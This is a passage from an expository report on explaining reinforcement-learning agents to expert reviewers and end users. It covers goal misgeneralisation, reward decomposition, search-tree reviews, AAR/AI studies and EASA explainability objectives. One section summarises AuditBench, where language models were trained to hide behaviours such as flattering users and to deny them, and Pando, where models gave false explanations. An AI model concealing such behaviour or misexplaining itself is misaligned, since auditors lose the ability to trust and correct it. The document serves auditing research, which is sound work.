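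Watching any number of clips from training levels would not have revealed the CoinRun agent's wrong goal to an expert. The expert can help by pointing out what is true in every training level but not always in the real world. Suppose every stop line in the taxiing simulator is at the end of a straight stretch. A policy could learn to stop where the straight ends, and it would then roll across a stop line halfway along one. A pilot could spot this problem because pilots know where airports put stop lines, which a machine-learning engineer may never have considered.

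The accidental pattern may be easy to break once somebody has identified it. When Langosco's team put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. If the policy is a small tree, a reader may notice the wrong goal without new test levels. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* describes a grid world whose goal was always in the top right corner and whose lava never moved. The problem was visible in the tree's rules, and a retrained tree worked with random positions and was still readable.

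Developers can also use training that depends less on somebody spotting the pattern. Suppose the coin is out of place in one CoinRun level in 1,000. An agent that always misses it there loses an average of only 0.01 points per level, so ordinary training barely corrects it. But the agent's regret in that level, which is the best possible reward minus the reward it earned, is the full ten points. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that minimises the largest expected regret. It proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible if training only approximately maximises average reward, but not if it approximately minimises the largest regret. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based training methods were more robust than standard training, but they did not always find a policy with minimal regret. The method also needs some levels that distinguish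 the two goals. If the simulator can only produce stop lines at the end of a straight, an agent that pursues the wrong goal has zero regret in every level.

Reviewers would benefit from knowing in advance which wrong goal to look for. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, then let them choose between pairs of other objects. The researchers gave each object a score based on some of the pairs, and these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would prefer in 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did. Langosco's team had found the opposite in a different maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature an agent learns to pursue seems to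 depend on the particular colours and shapes, so a reviewer should test both.

Brown and Young also trained many of the agents on a second object after the first, and found that the agents still valued features of the first object that were irrelevant to the second task. Similarly, if a developer retrains the taxiing policy with stop lines in new places, the habit of stopping at the end of a straight may weaken but not disappear. So the reviewers should test for the old goal as well as the new one, which requires a record of everything the policy was trained on, including tasks the developer has since dropped. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from such a record quite accurately, but so far it only covers small mazes.

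### A value estimate with a different goal

Many agents have two parts: a policy that chooses actions and an estimate of future reward that guides the policy's training. Langosco and colleagues found that these two parts of their CoinRun agent had learned different wrong goals. The estimate of future reward was highest next to the wall at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made the wall passable. If the policy had shared that goal, the agent would have stopped at the wall, but in all 114 cases in which it got there, it kept going right and passed through.

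Explanations based on the value estimate may therefore describe a goal that the policy does not have. Some of the clip selectors described earlier use such estimates to choose which clips an expert sees. An agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value avoids this problem, because the explanation uses the same Q-values that determine the action.

### Splitting a Q-value into its parts

Reward decomposition uses this second kind of agent to show what it expects to gain and lose from each action. The developer divides the reward into parts with a clear meaning, and the network learns a separate Q-value for each. The agent adds them up and takes the action with the highest total:

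Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Suppose the taxiing aircraft is approaching a stop line, and its reward has three parts: points for reaching the gate early, a penalty of 100 for crossing the line, and a small penalty for jolting the passengers. These are invented Q-values:

| Command | Early arrival | Crossing the line | Comfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No braking | 12 | −30 | 0 | −18 |
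| Gentle braking | 9 | −4 | −1 | 4 |
| Hard braking | 5 | 0 | −6 | −1 |

The policy brakes gently. From the totals alone, a pilot would learn only that gentle braking scores five points higher. The parts show that this score includes an expected loss of 4 from crossing the line. With a penalty of 100, and ignoring discounting, that is an estimated 4% chance of crossing. Gentle braking still scores higher because the passengers arrive earlier and are spared a jolt. No pilot would accept that trade-off. The developer could then raise the penalty and retrain the policy. A machine-learning engineer could read the same table but might not know whether 4% is too high.

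Like HIGHLIGHTS, reward decomposition relies on the agent's own estimates, so it can miss dangers the agent has not learned about, such as ice. It would not have revealed the CoinRun agent's wrong goal, because that agent's reward had only one part. The developer also has to build reward decomposition into the agent before training, so it cannot explain a trained network that has only one Q-value per action.

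In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could use the parts to work out an agent's priorities. Their agents drove on a simulated motorway or played Pac-Man, and differed in how much reward they received for behaviours such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane. After exclusions, the motorway study had 127 Mechanical Turk workers and the Pac-Man study had 159. Participants saw states chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, shown as short videos or as still images with bar charts of the Q-values. For each pair of rewards, they then judged which the agent preferred, if either.

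The bar charts significantly improved the answers in both studies, while HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man. One motorway agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, a fairly small difference. The shares of correct answers about it were:

| | Random states | HIGHLIGHTS states |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 18% | 26% |
| Images with bar charts | 44% | 55% |

People who saw only videos did no better than guessing, which would give 33% with three possible answers. Among people who saw bar charts, the advantage of HIGHLIGHTS could easily be due to chance, and overall, bar charts with HIGHLIGHTS were not significantly better than bar charts with random states.

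Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the test suited the method very well, because its questions were about exactly what the bars display. Participants had to identify only what the agents preferred, whereas a pilot would have to judge whether the preference is acceptable. Huber and colleagues compare the result with those of two similar Pac-Man studies. Participants earned 37% of the available points with saliency maps, about half with counterfactuals and 60% with reward decomposition. The studies had different participants and somewhat different tasks, so this ranking is only a rough guide. Rachum and colleagues know of no study that compares explanation methods on the same set of planted faults. Their proposed benchmark would do so with several kinds of fault, including a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high and cases of goal misgeneralisation, but it has no results yet.

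### Impossible futures in Tug of War

Some agents predict the consequences of their actions before they choose. If people can read these predictions, they can look for ones that break the rules of the task. Such a prediction proves that the agent has learned something false, even if the action it chose looks sensible. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) applies this check to an agent that plays a strategy game.

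They built the game, Tug of War, with StarCraft 2's software. Two players face each other across a map with two lanes, and each has a base at their end of each lane. Every 30 seconds, each player chooses one lane and buys buildings there. Each building then produces one soldier per round, which marches towards the enemy base and attacks whatever is in the way. Each of the three types of soldier beats one of the others, as in rock, paper, scissors. Players can also buy buildings that increase their income. The first to destroy an enemy base wins. If nobody has done so after 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

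The agent has three learned parts. One ranks the possible actions, another predicts the state of the game 30 seconds later, and the third estimates the probability of winning from a given state. To choose an action, the agent builds a search tree:

1. From the current state, it takes its own 20 most promising actions and the opponent's ten most promising ones, and predicts the result of each of the 200 combinations.
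2. From each predicted state, it considers five more actions of its own and three of the opponent's, which gives up to 3,000 predicted states a minute into the future.
3. It estimates the probability of winning from each of these.
4. It works backwards through the tree, assuming that the opponent always makes the reply that is worst for the agent, and picks the action with the best result.

The agent trained for two days by playing against earlier versions of itself, and the researchers thought it was probably better than most people with some experience of the game. Its states consist of quantities a person can understand, such as the health of each base and the number of soldiers of each type in each quarter of a lane, so reviewers could read any step of the tree, although nobody could read the whole tree. The interface first showed only the line of play the agent rated best, and reviewers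 could open others.

Five people examined the agent together in several sessions totaling about four hours. Three were the system's main software developers, and the other two had designed the agent and its training. They concentrated on 13 games the agent had lost, because lost games were more likely to contain errors. Early decisions were uninformative because almost every action had the same estimated chance of winning. The reviewers therefore looked at moments just before the estimated chance of winning suddenly fell, and at decisions where the estimates varied widely between actions.

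They found several predictions that could not come true:

- A base that was almost destroyed at decision 39 had more health at decision 40. Damage in this game is permanent.
- The opponent had two soldiers of a type called immortals, but no building that could produce them.
- Neither player built anything in the bottom lane in either of two possible futures, yet the number of soldiers there differed between the two.
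- The agent's base had practically no health left, which should have ended the game. The agent predicted another round anyway and gave itself a chance of winning it.

The last error could make a losing line of play look better than a good one. The reviewers also found two almost identical futures in which the agent expected to win by destroying different bases. This suggests that the estimates of winning were unreliable, although such a difference is possible.

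To recognise these errors, the reviewers needed to know which futures the rules allow, but not which move was best. This makes the approach promising for agents that play better than any person. Similarly, a pilot could reject a prediction that an aircraft speeds up under full braking without knowing the ideal braking force. A wrong prediction that the rules allow is harder to judge. Damage in Tug of War is partly random and the agent predicts only one outcome, so some mismatches with the real game are inevitable.

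Once an expert has noticed one impossible prediction, a program can search for others like it. Lam and colleagues wrote a script that searched every tree from six of the lost games for predictions that a base would regain health. It found the error in four of the six games, shortly before the defeat, and in some cases the predicted health rose by more than ten percentage points. They suggest that the agent had encountered too few badly damaged bases late in its training, when it usually won, and needed more training with them.

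The study does not show how much the errors mattered. The team did not run the script on games the agent had won, so the same false predictions may be just as common in those games. They also do not report retraining the agent to see whether it would lose less often. Nobody had planted or counted the faults beforehand, so the share the reviewers found is unknown. All five reviewers had built the system they were examining, so they knew what each number in the tree meant and where the learned parts were likely to be weak. An outside expert would know the rules but would first have to learn to read the tree.

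This kind of inspection also requires an agent that makes explicit predictions. The gearbox network from the first section maps three numbers directly to a gear, so an engineer has no predictions to check. Even agents that plan may make predictions that nobody can read. Lam and colleagues expect this to become more common as tasks get more complex, since many systems plan with internal codes that have no fixed meaning.

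## How expert reviews are organised and how many faults they find

The five people who found impossible predictions in Tug of War had built the agent. An outside expert with the same search tree would have to work out where to start, what to compare and when to stop. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues at Oregon State University came to suspect that this extra work was one reason explanations helped people so little. *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* describes their early experiment, in which 124 people watched an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward decompositions, one saw both and one saw neither. Only the group that saw both gave significantly better descriptions of how the agent made its decisions than the group that saw neither. In all four groups, success at predicting the next move varied widely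 across the 14 decisions, and there was no sign that anyone improved with practice. The team then built the Tug of War agent, whose plans people can read, and later gave reviewers a procedure to follow.

### A procedure borrowed from the US Army

Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) introduced the procedure, called AAR/AI, in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*. The US Army devised after-action reviews in the mid-1970s to debrief soldiers after training, and medical teams and firefighters have since adapted them. An Army review is a group discussion that spreads lessons through a team, whereas AAR/AI guides one person who has to judge when to rely on an agent. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded AAR/AI through a project whose aims included acceptance testing, the checks a customer makes before taking over a system.

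A facilitator runs the session, and the expert does the assessing. Here are the seven steps, with invented examples for the taxiing policy:

| Step | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The facilitator explains the task and the rules of the review | The pilot will review 20 approaches to a stop line |
| 2 | The facilitator explains the agent's objective | Arrive early, never cross a line, avoid jolts |
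| 3 | The expert states what should happen next | Hard braking from 40 metres, because of the ice |
| 4 | The expert watches and describes what happened | Gentle braking until 15 metres, then hard braking |
| 5 | The expert suggests why, then sees the agent's explanation | The pilot suspects that the policy ignores ice, and a diagram shows that friction does not affect its braking |
| 6 | The expert decides whether to trust the agent with this decision and what should change | No, it should brake earlier on ice |
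| 7 | After the last decision, the expert draws overall conclusions | Acceptable on dry concrete but not on ice |

The expert repeats steps 3 to 6 for each decision or short run of decisions. The expert predicts the agent's action before seeing it, and suggests a reason before seeing the explanation. This makes it harder to accept the agent's decisions uncritically. Because the answers are in writing, a certifying authority could also compare several experts' reviews of the same decision.

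Dodge, Khanna and colleagues first tried the procedure with 11 students who knew strategy games but had not studied AI. Many reported that it kept their thinking organised, but it did not stop students from reading too much into the search tree. Several felt certain about the agent's long-term plan, although the agent looked only two rounds ahead.

In a second study, 22 students followed the procedure. Half could explore the search tree, and the other half saw only the possible actions and their estimated values. The students with the tree made 48 statements that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the others. The group without the tree reported only four problems, all disagreements with the agent's strategy, such as leaving money unspent. Students with the tree could also point to predictions that had not come true. However, in the 21 screen recordings that survived, ten students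 did nothing with the explanation except move around it and zoom. Many reviewers may therefore see only the part of an explanation that appears first.

### Sixty-five players and ten known faults

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of such a review so far and, unlike those studies, measured how many faults people missed. The researchers recruited 65 people who had at least ten hours' experience of real-time strategy games and had taken no classes in AI or machine learning. They assigned 33 to AAR/AI and 32 to a comparison group by coin toss.

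After a tutorial of 30 to 40 minutes, everyone watched the same Tug of War game, which paused at two decisions. At each one, they predicted the agent's move, watched it and then looked for problems in the same part of the search tree, which contained five known faults. Half of the ten faults were impossible predictions about the game, such as a damaged base that recovered. The others were wrong estimates of the outcome, such as an expected victory after the agent's own base had been destroyed.

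The comparison group described what the agent had just done and could then move around the tree freely. The AAR/AI group also had to explain why the agent had done it and what they would change. They answered similar questions about every problem they reported, could label each problem, and had to finish one row of the tree before starting another.

The researchers gave each report up to one point for marking the right place and up to one for describing the fault, with half a point for a partly correct description. Recall is the share of the 20 available points that a person earned. Precision is the points earned divided by twice the number of reports. Someone who filed 12 reports and fully identified three faults would have a recall of 6/20, or 30%, and a precision of 6/24, or 25%.

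| Average per person | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall, all faults | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Recall, impossible predictions | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| Recall, wrong estimates of the outcome | 20.8% | 7.5% |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The procedure nearly tripled recall, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Precision improved less, and that improvement was only just statistically significant. More people found each of the ten faults with AAR/AI than without it. Khanna and colleagues report that AAR/AI users were almost six times as likely to find any given fault, but this figure is an odds ratio. If 10% of the comparison group found a fault, an odds ratio of six would mean that about 40% of the AAR/AI group found it, four times the share.

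The study cannot separate the effect of the questions from the effects of the labels, the fixed order and the extra time that AAR/AI users spent. People whose labels referred to the AI's reasoning, to numbers or to concepts from the game tended to find more faults. Labelling may have helped them see patterns, or the people who understood the agent best may simply have chosen better labels.

This search was easier than a certification review in several ways. Participants knew that the agent would lose. The researchers had cut the tree down to five of the agent's 20 candidate moves and made sure it contained all ten faults. They had also exaggerated nine of the faults, because people in trial runs rarely noticed some of the originals. The fault they left unchanged was the only one nobody in the comparison group found.

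However, the sessions lasted only two hours, and nobody told the participants what counted as a fault. A test pilot would have more time and far more experience of the task. Nobody has repeated the experiment with professionals, so it is unclear how much better they would do.

### How many reviewers a policy needs

A single reviewer would have missed most of these faults. As a rough calculation, treat the recall of 23% as the chance that one reviewer finds a given fault. If reviewers work independently, the chance that at least one of n reviewers finds it is

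1 − (1 − 0.23)ⁿ

At least one of five reviewers would find the fault about 73% of the time. Raising that to 90% would take nine reviewers, or 28 if each had only the comparison group's recall of 8%.

In the earlier example, one policy in five has a serious fault. If a single reviewer with 23% recall finds nothing, the chance that the policy is faulty falls only from 20% to about 16%. If nine such reviewers working independently find nothing, it falls to about 2%.

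This is too optimistic, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose half the faults are easy and half are hard, and that 44% of reviewers would notice each easy fault but only 2% would notice each hard one. The average is still 23%, but nine reviewers would find nearly all the easy faults and only about 17% of the hard ones, or 58% overall. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would help little with the rest. Adding someone with different knowledge, such as a maintenance engineer, or giving some reviewers another type of explanation would probably help more.

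More reviewers also produce more reports to check. At the rate in Khanna's study, nine people would submit nearly 120 reports, many of them duplicates or mistakes. The developer could save work by turning confirmed reports into automatic searches, as the Tug of War developers did with the recovering bases.

### What counts as a good explanation

Khanna's team could calculate recall only because they knew where the faults were. Most studies of explanations use easier measures. Gyevnar and Towers criticise researchers for relying on people's own ratings of how well they understood an agent, and propose measuring what people can do with an explanation. Their proposed measures follow the distinction they draw between debugging an agent and teaming with it.

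| Purpose | Measure | Possible question about the taxiing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Predicting the next action | How hard will it brake here? |
| Debugging | Identifying the goal | Which of these four rewards did it learn from? |
| Debugging | Identifying a sub-goal | What is it trying to do over the next ten seconds? |
| Debugging | Finding a change that alters the action | How much closer must the line be before it brakes hard? |
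| Teaming | Completing the task | How well do the pilot and the policy taxi together? |
| Teaming | Conflict | How often do they work against each other? |

Time taken is a noisy measure for both purposes. Predictions of the agent's next action are easy to check, but an agent may take thousands of actions on the way to its goal, so a reviewer could predict many correctly and still not understand what the agent is trying to achieve. Asking reviewers to identify the goal covers the whole task, but a developer has to train a separate agent for each possible answer. Sub-goals have no agreed definition. Asking what would change the agent's action can't test counterfactual explanations, because they usually contain the answer. When a person and an agent work as a team, they may complete the task well even if the explanation didn't help.

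The debugging measures also do not test whether reviewers find faults. A pilot who correctly predicts that the policy will brake gently on ice still has to recognise that this is dangerous. An explanation that improves predictions may still be useful in a review, but its effect on recall needs a separate test.

### Four explanations and four goals

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) applied one of these measures in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, staying alive, and losing a life as quickly as possible. One hundred people recruited online saw a moment from a game and an explanation of the agent's decision, then chose the agent's goal from the four. Each person answered four questions for each type of explanation. Guessing would be right 25% of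 the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map for the next action | 22.5% |

With 400 answers per explanation, the last two results are close enough to 25% that chance could explain them. The reward forecast did better mainly because one goal was easier to identify. Only the agent trying to lose a life expected negative rewards, and people identified its goal 50.5% of the time. For the other three goals, the average was about 30%.

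The video was the only explanation that helped people do better than guessing for all four goals, but just 11 of the 100 people identified all four agents correctly with it. People most often confused goals that lead to similar behaviour, such as eating dots and eating energy pills. These results favour explanations that show behaviour over time, but they also suggest that a short video is not enough for a reviewer to find a wrong goal, especially without a list of possible goals to choose from.

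People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, but only about 24% of those were correct. When they saw only the next action, their very confident answers were correct 20.8% of the time, less often than their neutral ones. With the videos, however, 60.3% of their very confident answers were correct.

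The participants were not experts, and the median time for the whole survey was about 14 minutes. Some wrote that the explanations or the task confused them. Experts with proper training might well do better, especially with the reward forecasts, which participants found the hardest to understand. But showing this would require a similar test, because Towers and colleagues found that people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how accurately they used it.

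### Scoring an explanation by the repair

EvalXRL, the benchmark that Rachum and colleagues proposed in August 2026, would skip these intermediate measures and test whether an explanation helps someone fix a broken agent. The researchers plan to plant a fault, give an AI coding agent the program and one explanation method, and let it use the method repeatedly as it investigates. It then changes the code or retrains the broken agent and submits the result. The repair score is

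(performance after repair − performance when broken) / (performance without the fault − performance when broken)

with anything below 0 or above 1 counted as 0 or 1. For example, suppose a cooling controller scores 90 when it works properly and 40 with the fault. If the coding agent brings it back to 75 with the help of HIGHLIGHTS clips, the repair score is 35/50, or 0.7. If it reaches 65 without any explanation, that score is 0.5, so the clips deserve credit for only 0.2.

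In another comparison, the coding agent would be told exactly what is wrong. If it still can't restore full performance, the remaining difficulty is in the repair, not the diagnosis. Rachum and colleagues also expect different methods to help with different faults, and at least one method to make at least one repair worse by drawing attention to a real but irrelevant symptom.

EvalXRL is still a design. Even good results would not show whether the same explanations help people, because a coding agent may learn more than a pilot from a long table of numbers and less from a video. Rachum and colleagues suggest checking this with a small study of people who have programming experience. That study would still not cover domain experts, who may recognise a fault immediately but not know how to repair it. Recall on planted faults seems the better measure for them, because it separates finding a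 fault from fixing it.

### When a good tool does not help the investigator

Audits of language models already provide some evidence that explanations can fail to help an investigator. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses about what was wrong, and succeeded if any guess was right.

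With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using another language model to write varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text. When the investigator had to write the openings itself, the tool did not help, and in two thirds of those runs the investigator never used it. Tools that examined a model's internal workings helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the three best tools that only varied the prompts. One tool that altered these workings to make the model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

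Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for when a tool reveals useful evidence when tested alone but does not help an investigator find the fault. Some investigators hardly used the tool, some followed irrelevant signals, and others saw the right evidence but did not work out what it meant. A pilot could fail in the same ways with a saliency map or a decision tree. Developers should therefore test the explanation together with the reviewer and the procedure.

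In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools add anything to plain examples of a model's behaviour. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no according to hidden rules, each of which used one to four of ten named inputs. Other language models then tried to work out each rule from ten examples and predict further answers. When the trained models had not learned to explain themselves, the predictions were 75.0% correct with the examples alone and 79.7% with the best tool, which estimated how much each input affected the answer. Most of the other tools that examined the models' internal workings made no reliable difference.

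Some of the models had learned to explain their answers. Truthful explanations raised accuracy to 81.8%, more than any tool did. False explanations, which named inputs the rule did not use, lowered it to 73.1%, slightly below the result with examples alone. Neither benchmark tested control policies or human reviewers, so the percentages do not apply to the taxiing policy. But both benchmarks show why any test of an explanation should include a group that sees only the agent's behaviour.

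### What 300 clean episodes can support

An inspection may also find nothing because the policy fails too rarely. If the policy fails in a share p of episodes, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean episodes, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. At an airport where aircraft taxi 1,000 times a day, that would mean up to ten failures a day. To support a rate below one in a million, a developer would need three million clean episodes.

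The bound also assumes that somebody would notice every failure. If a reviewer notices only one failure in four, 300 episodes without a reported failure support a failure rate below about 4%, not 1%. A program should count failures that are easy to define, such as crossing a stop line. Experts are more useful for failures that nobody has defined yet.

The episodes also have to resemble those that will occur in operation. If one approach in 1,000 is icy, 300 random episodes will probably include no ice, so the developer needs a separate set of icy ones. A pilot can suggest which conditions need their own set, but the number of sets grows quickly if the dangerous cases are combinations, such as ice with a tailwind and worn tyres.

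If the simulator overestimates grip on ice, every episode contains the same error, and simulating three million episodes will not reduce it. Reviewers may not notice the error, because the simulated aircraft behaves consistently. The developer has to compare simulated stopping distances with measured ones and then test the policy on a real taxiway. Real tests are slow and expensive, so there will be far fewer of them. After 30 stops on real ice without a failure, the failure rate there could still be as high as 10%.

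### When the expert is wrong

Reviewers can also reject sound behaviour. Some students in the second AAR/AI study objected that the agent had bought nothing in round 36 although it had money left. They were applying a sensible rule, that unspent money is wasted, but the agent won the game in the next round, so a purchase would probably have made little difference.

Nobody has properly measured how often experts make this mistake. Precision in Khanna's study was 17.9%, but repeated reports of the same fault and incomplete descriptions lowered that figure, so it does not mean that 82% of the reports were false alarms. The researchers also counted only the ten faults on their list, so a valid objection to anything else would have earned no points.

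Adding reviewers also makes false alarms more likely. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound policy, and a single objection blocks approval, nine independent reviewers would block a sound policy 37% of the time. An objection should therefore be tested before the policy is rejected or retrained.

AAR/AI helps here because in step 6 the expert says what the agent should have done instead. Suppose the policy approaches a stop line faster than pilots usually do and then brakes once, firmly. A pilot objects, saying they would have started braking earlier. The developer can run both versions from the same starting points, 1,000 times each, and count how often the aircraft crosses the line. If neither version ever crosses it, the simulator results don't support the objection as far as stopping is concerned. But the pilot may have been worried about brake temperature, which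 the simulator doesn't model. The comparison can't test that concern, so the facilitator needs to record the reason for the objection as well as the preferred action.

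## What end users need while the agent is running

An end user has seconds to accept, question or override an agent's action, often while doing other work and with no access to the model. An explanation helps only if the user can take it in before the decision is due. A reviewer who doubts an action, by contrast, can ask the developer to simulate the alternative 1,000 times.

For example, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a possible trial in which Project Bluebird's agent would watch live traffic over London and recommend turns and altitude changes. A controller would accept, modify or override each recommendation and give all instructions to the pilots. So far the agent has run only in simulation.

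### A conflict five minutes away

In an invented case, aircraft A flies east and aircraft B flies north at the same altitude. Both travel at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. A is 40 miles from the point where their paths cross, and B is 44 miles from it. For equal speeds and paths at right angles,

closest distance = difference in distance to the crossing point / √2 = 4 / 1.41 = 2.8 miles

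They will be that close in about five minutes, and the controller has to keep them at least 5 miles apart. The agent recommends turning A 10 degrees left, which would increase their closest distance to 8 miles. Before the trial, an expert would have examined the same policy quite differently.

| | Controller, during the conflict | Certifying expert, before the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Turn A left by 10 degrees | Recommendations for thousands of crossings at different angles, speeds and distances |
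| Reason | B is closing from the right and will pass 2.8 miles away | How the reward weighs separation against staying on route |
| Alternative | No turn if B were 4 miles further back | Whether the policy really stops recommending the turn when the developer moves B |
| Limits | A warning if the traffic or the data are unusual | Which traffic the training covered, and what happens when radar data arrive late |
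| If not satisfied | Gives the pilots a different instruction | Asks for restrictions, retraining or refusal |

If the agent often turns aircraft too sharply, it may be because its reward puts too much weight on staying close to the route. The expert could discover that, but the controller could not learn it from any description of the present traffic.

### Five attributes of an operational explanation

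EASA lists five attributes that make operational explainability something an applicant can assess: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity.

An understandable explanation is clear and unambiguous to someone in the middle of the task. Controllers speak to pilots in standard phrases, so they would understand "turn left 10 degrees" immediately but would need much more effort to interpret a list of input weights.

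An explanation is relevant if it lets the user judge whether the action is appropriate. EASA's suggested contents include the goal of the action, the trade-offs behind it, the parts of the situation the system considered and the sources of its data. For the crossing, the predicted distance of 2.8 miles is probably the most useful item, because the controller can check it against the radar screen.

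EASA wants an explanation's level of abstraction, meaning how much detail it gives, to depend on the situation, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the system. An urgent situation calls for a short explanation, and a novice may need more detail than an experienced user. Adjusting the detail to the user's trust is riskier. EASA expects users who trust the system to accept less detail, but a controller who trusts it too much would then see less of the information that could correct that trust. It seems safer to set a minimum level of detail for each task and let users ask for more, which EASA also recommends.

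Timeliness concerns when the explanation arrives. If a system can lower an aircraft's undercarriage, the crew needs to know before it does so, because the action changes how the aircraft flies. EASA sees no benefit in real-time explanations in time-critical situations, so the explanation can come afterwards. In the moment, users have to rely on what they learned in training about how the system works, which EASA calls latent explainability.

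EASA addresses validity in a single sentence, in objective EXP-17: the applicant should ensure that the explanation is valid. It suggests ways to comply for each of the other four attributes but none for validity. The other four are worth little without it, because a clear, relevant, concise and prompt explanation will readily mislead the controller if it is false.

### How the need grows with the system's authority

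EASA expects users to need more explanation as the system takes over more of the work. At Level 1A, where a system only improves the information on a display, existing rules for cockpit design are enough. At Level 1B, an assistant might suggest a diversion airport, and the crew needs to know the reasons because the crew still makes the decision. Level 2A systems carry out tasks such as configuring the aircraft for landing, under a fixed division of labour, and report on what they do. At Level 2B, a virtual co-pilot would share strategies with the human pilot, so each may have to argue for a different plan. At Level 3A, one person on the ground might oversee several drones, intervening only when necessary, and would need enough information to know when that is.

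At Level 3B there is no end user, so no one needs explanations while the agent is running. They are needed only before approval or after an incident. The Bluebird case study places its proposed trial on the boundary between Levels 1 and 2.

Giving the system more authority also leaves the user less practised at judging it. The case study warns that good automation, even if it only gives advice, gradually moves controllers from directing traffic to watching a system do it. They then lose track of the traffic and may be slow to step in when a recommendation is wrong. Explanations could keep controllers involved, but reading them takes attention away from the radar screen. In a paper for a September 2026 aviation conference, EASA likewise warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal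 operations.

### Signals the developer has to build in

Controllers need to know when the agent is in a situation it can't handle, and they can't learn this from the reason for a single action. Four of EASA's objectives require separate signals to warn them.

| Objective | What the system must do | Example for the conflict adviser |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | Indicate how confident it is in its output | Show how strongly the policy prefers the left turn |
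| EXP-05 | Check that inputs are within the approved range and distribution | Compare the current traffic with the approved conditions |
| EXP-06 | Check that outputs are within the approved performance limits | Check that the turn keeps the aircraft 5 miles apart |
| EXP-07 | Check that confidence is at the specified level | Warn the controller when the preference is too weak |

The developer has to design these in advance, because each threshold needs testing and some signals depend on networks trained alongside the policy.

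Confidence is hard to define for a learned policy. One possible measure in the Bluebird case study is how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities over the possible actions. This shows how firmly the agent prefers an action, not whether the action is safe. A taxiing policy that always brakes gently on ice would appear completely certain. Another possible measure is the agent's estimate of future reward, since a sudden drop may mean the situation is getting worse. But a low estimate only means the agent expects less reward, and in CoinRun the estimate even tracked a different goal from the one the policy pursued.

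Either signal therefore needs calibration against real outcomes. If the display shows 95%, about 95 in 100 such recommendations should keep the aircraft far enough apart. A signal that is accurate on average can still be wrong in some conditions. If storms account for one recommendation in 20, the adviser could be right 60% of the time in storms and 97% of the time otherwise, and the average would still be about 95%. The developer should calibrate the signal separately for each difficult condition.

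The distribution check in EXP-05 can catch unusual combinations of ordinary inputs, such as fast taxiing on ice. A common method measures how far a combination lies from the training data. For two inputs, expressed as standard deviations from their averages (z₁ and z₂) and with correlation ρ, the squared distance is

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose that in training, aircraft at higher altitudes usually flew faster, with a correlation of 0.9. An aircraft 1.5 standard deviations above average in both altitude and speed has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.5 from the training average. An aircraft at the same altitude but 1.5 standard deviations below average in speed has a distance of 6.7, although neither value is unusual by itself.

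Neither this check nor the range check would detect old data. Suppose B's position in the earlier example is 30 seconds old. B is actually 40 miles from the crossing point, so without a turn the two aircraft would arrive there together. The recommended turn would leave them 4.9 miles apart, just below the minimum, instead of 8. Every input looks normal, and the agent's confidence may be high. The system has to check the age of each position as well as its value. One question in the case study is how the system should behave when it can't guarantee the quality of its data.

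Warnings also have drawbacks. If a monitor checks the traffic every five seconds and raises a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, the controller gets about six false alarms in an eight-hour shift. After a few weeks, many controllers would probably start to dismiss them. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real problems. EXP-18 requires user training to include procedures for responding to these signals, and EXP-19 requires information about unsafe conditions to arrive in time for the user to act. With the adviser, the obvious response to a warning is to return to manual control, but that gives the controller more work just when the traffic is unusual.

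### Explanations compete with the task

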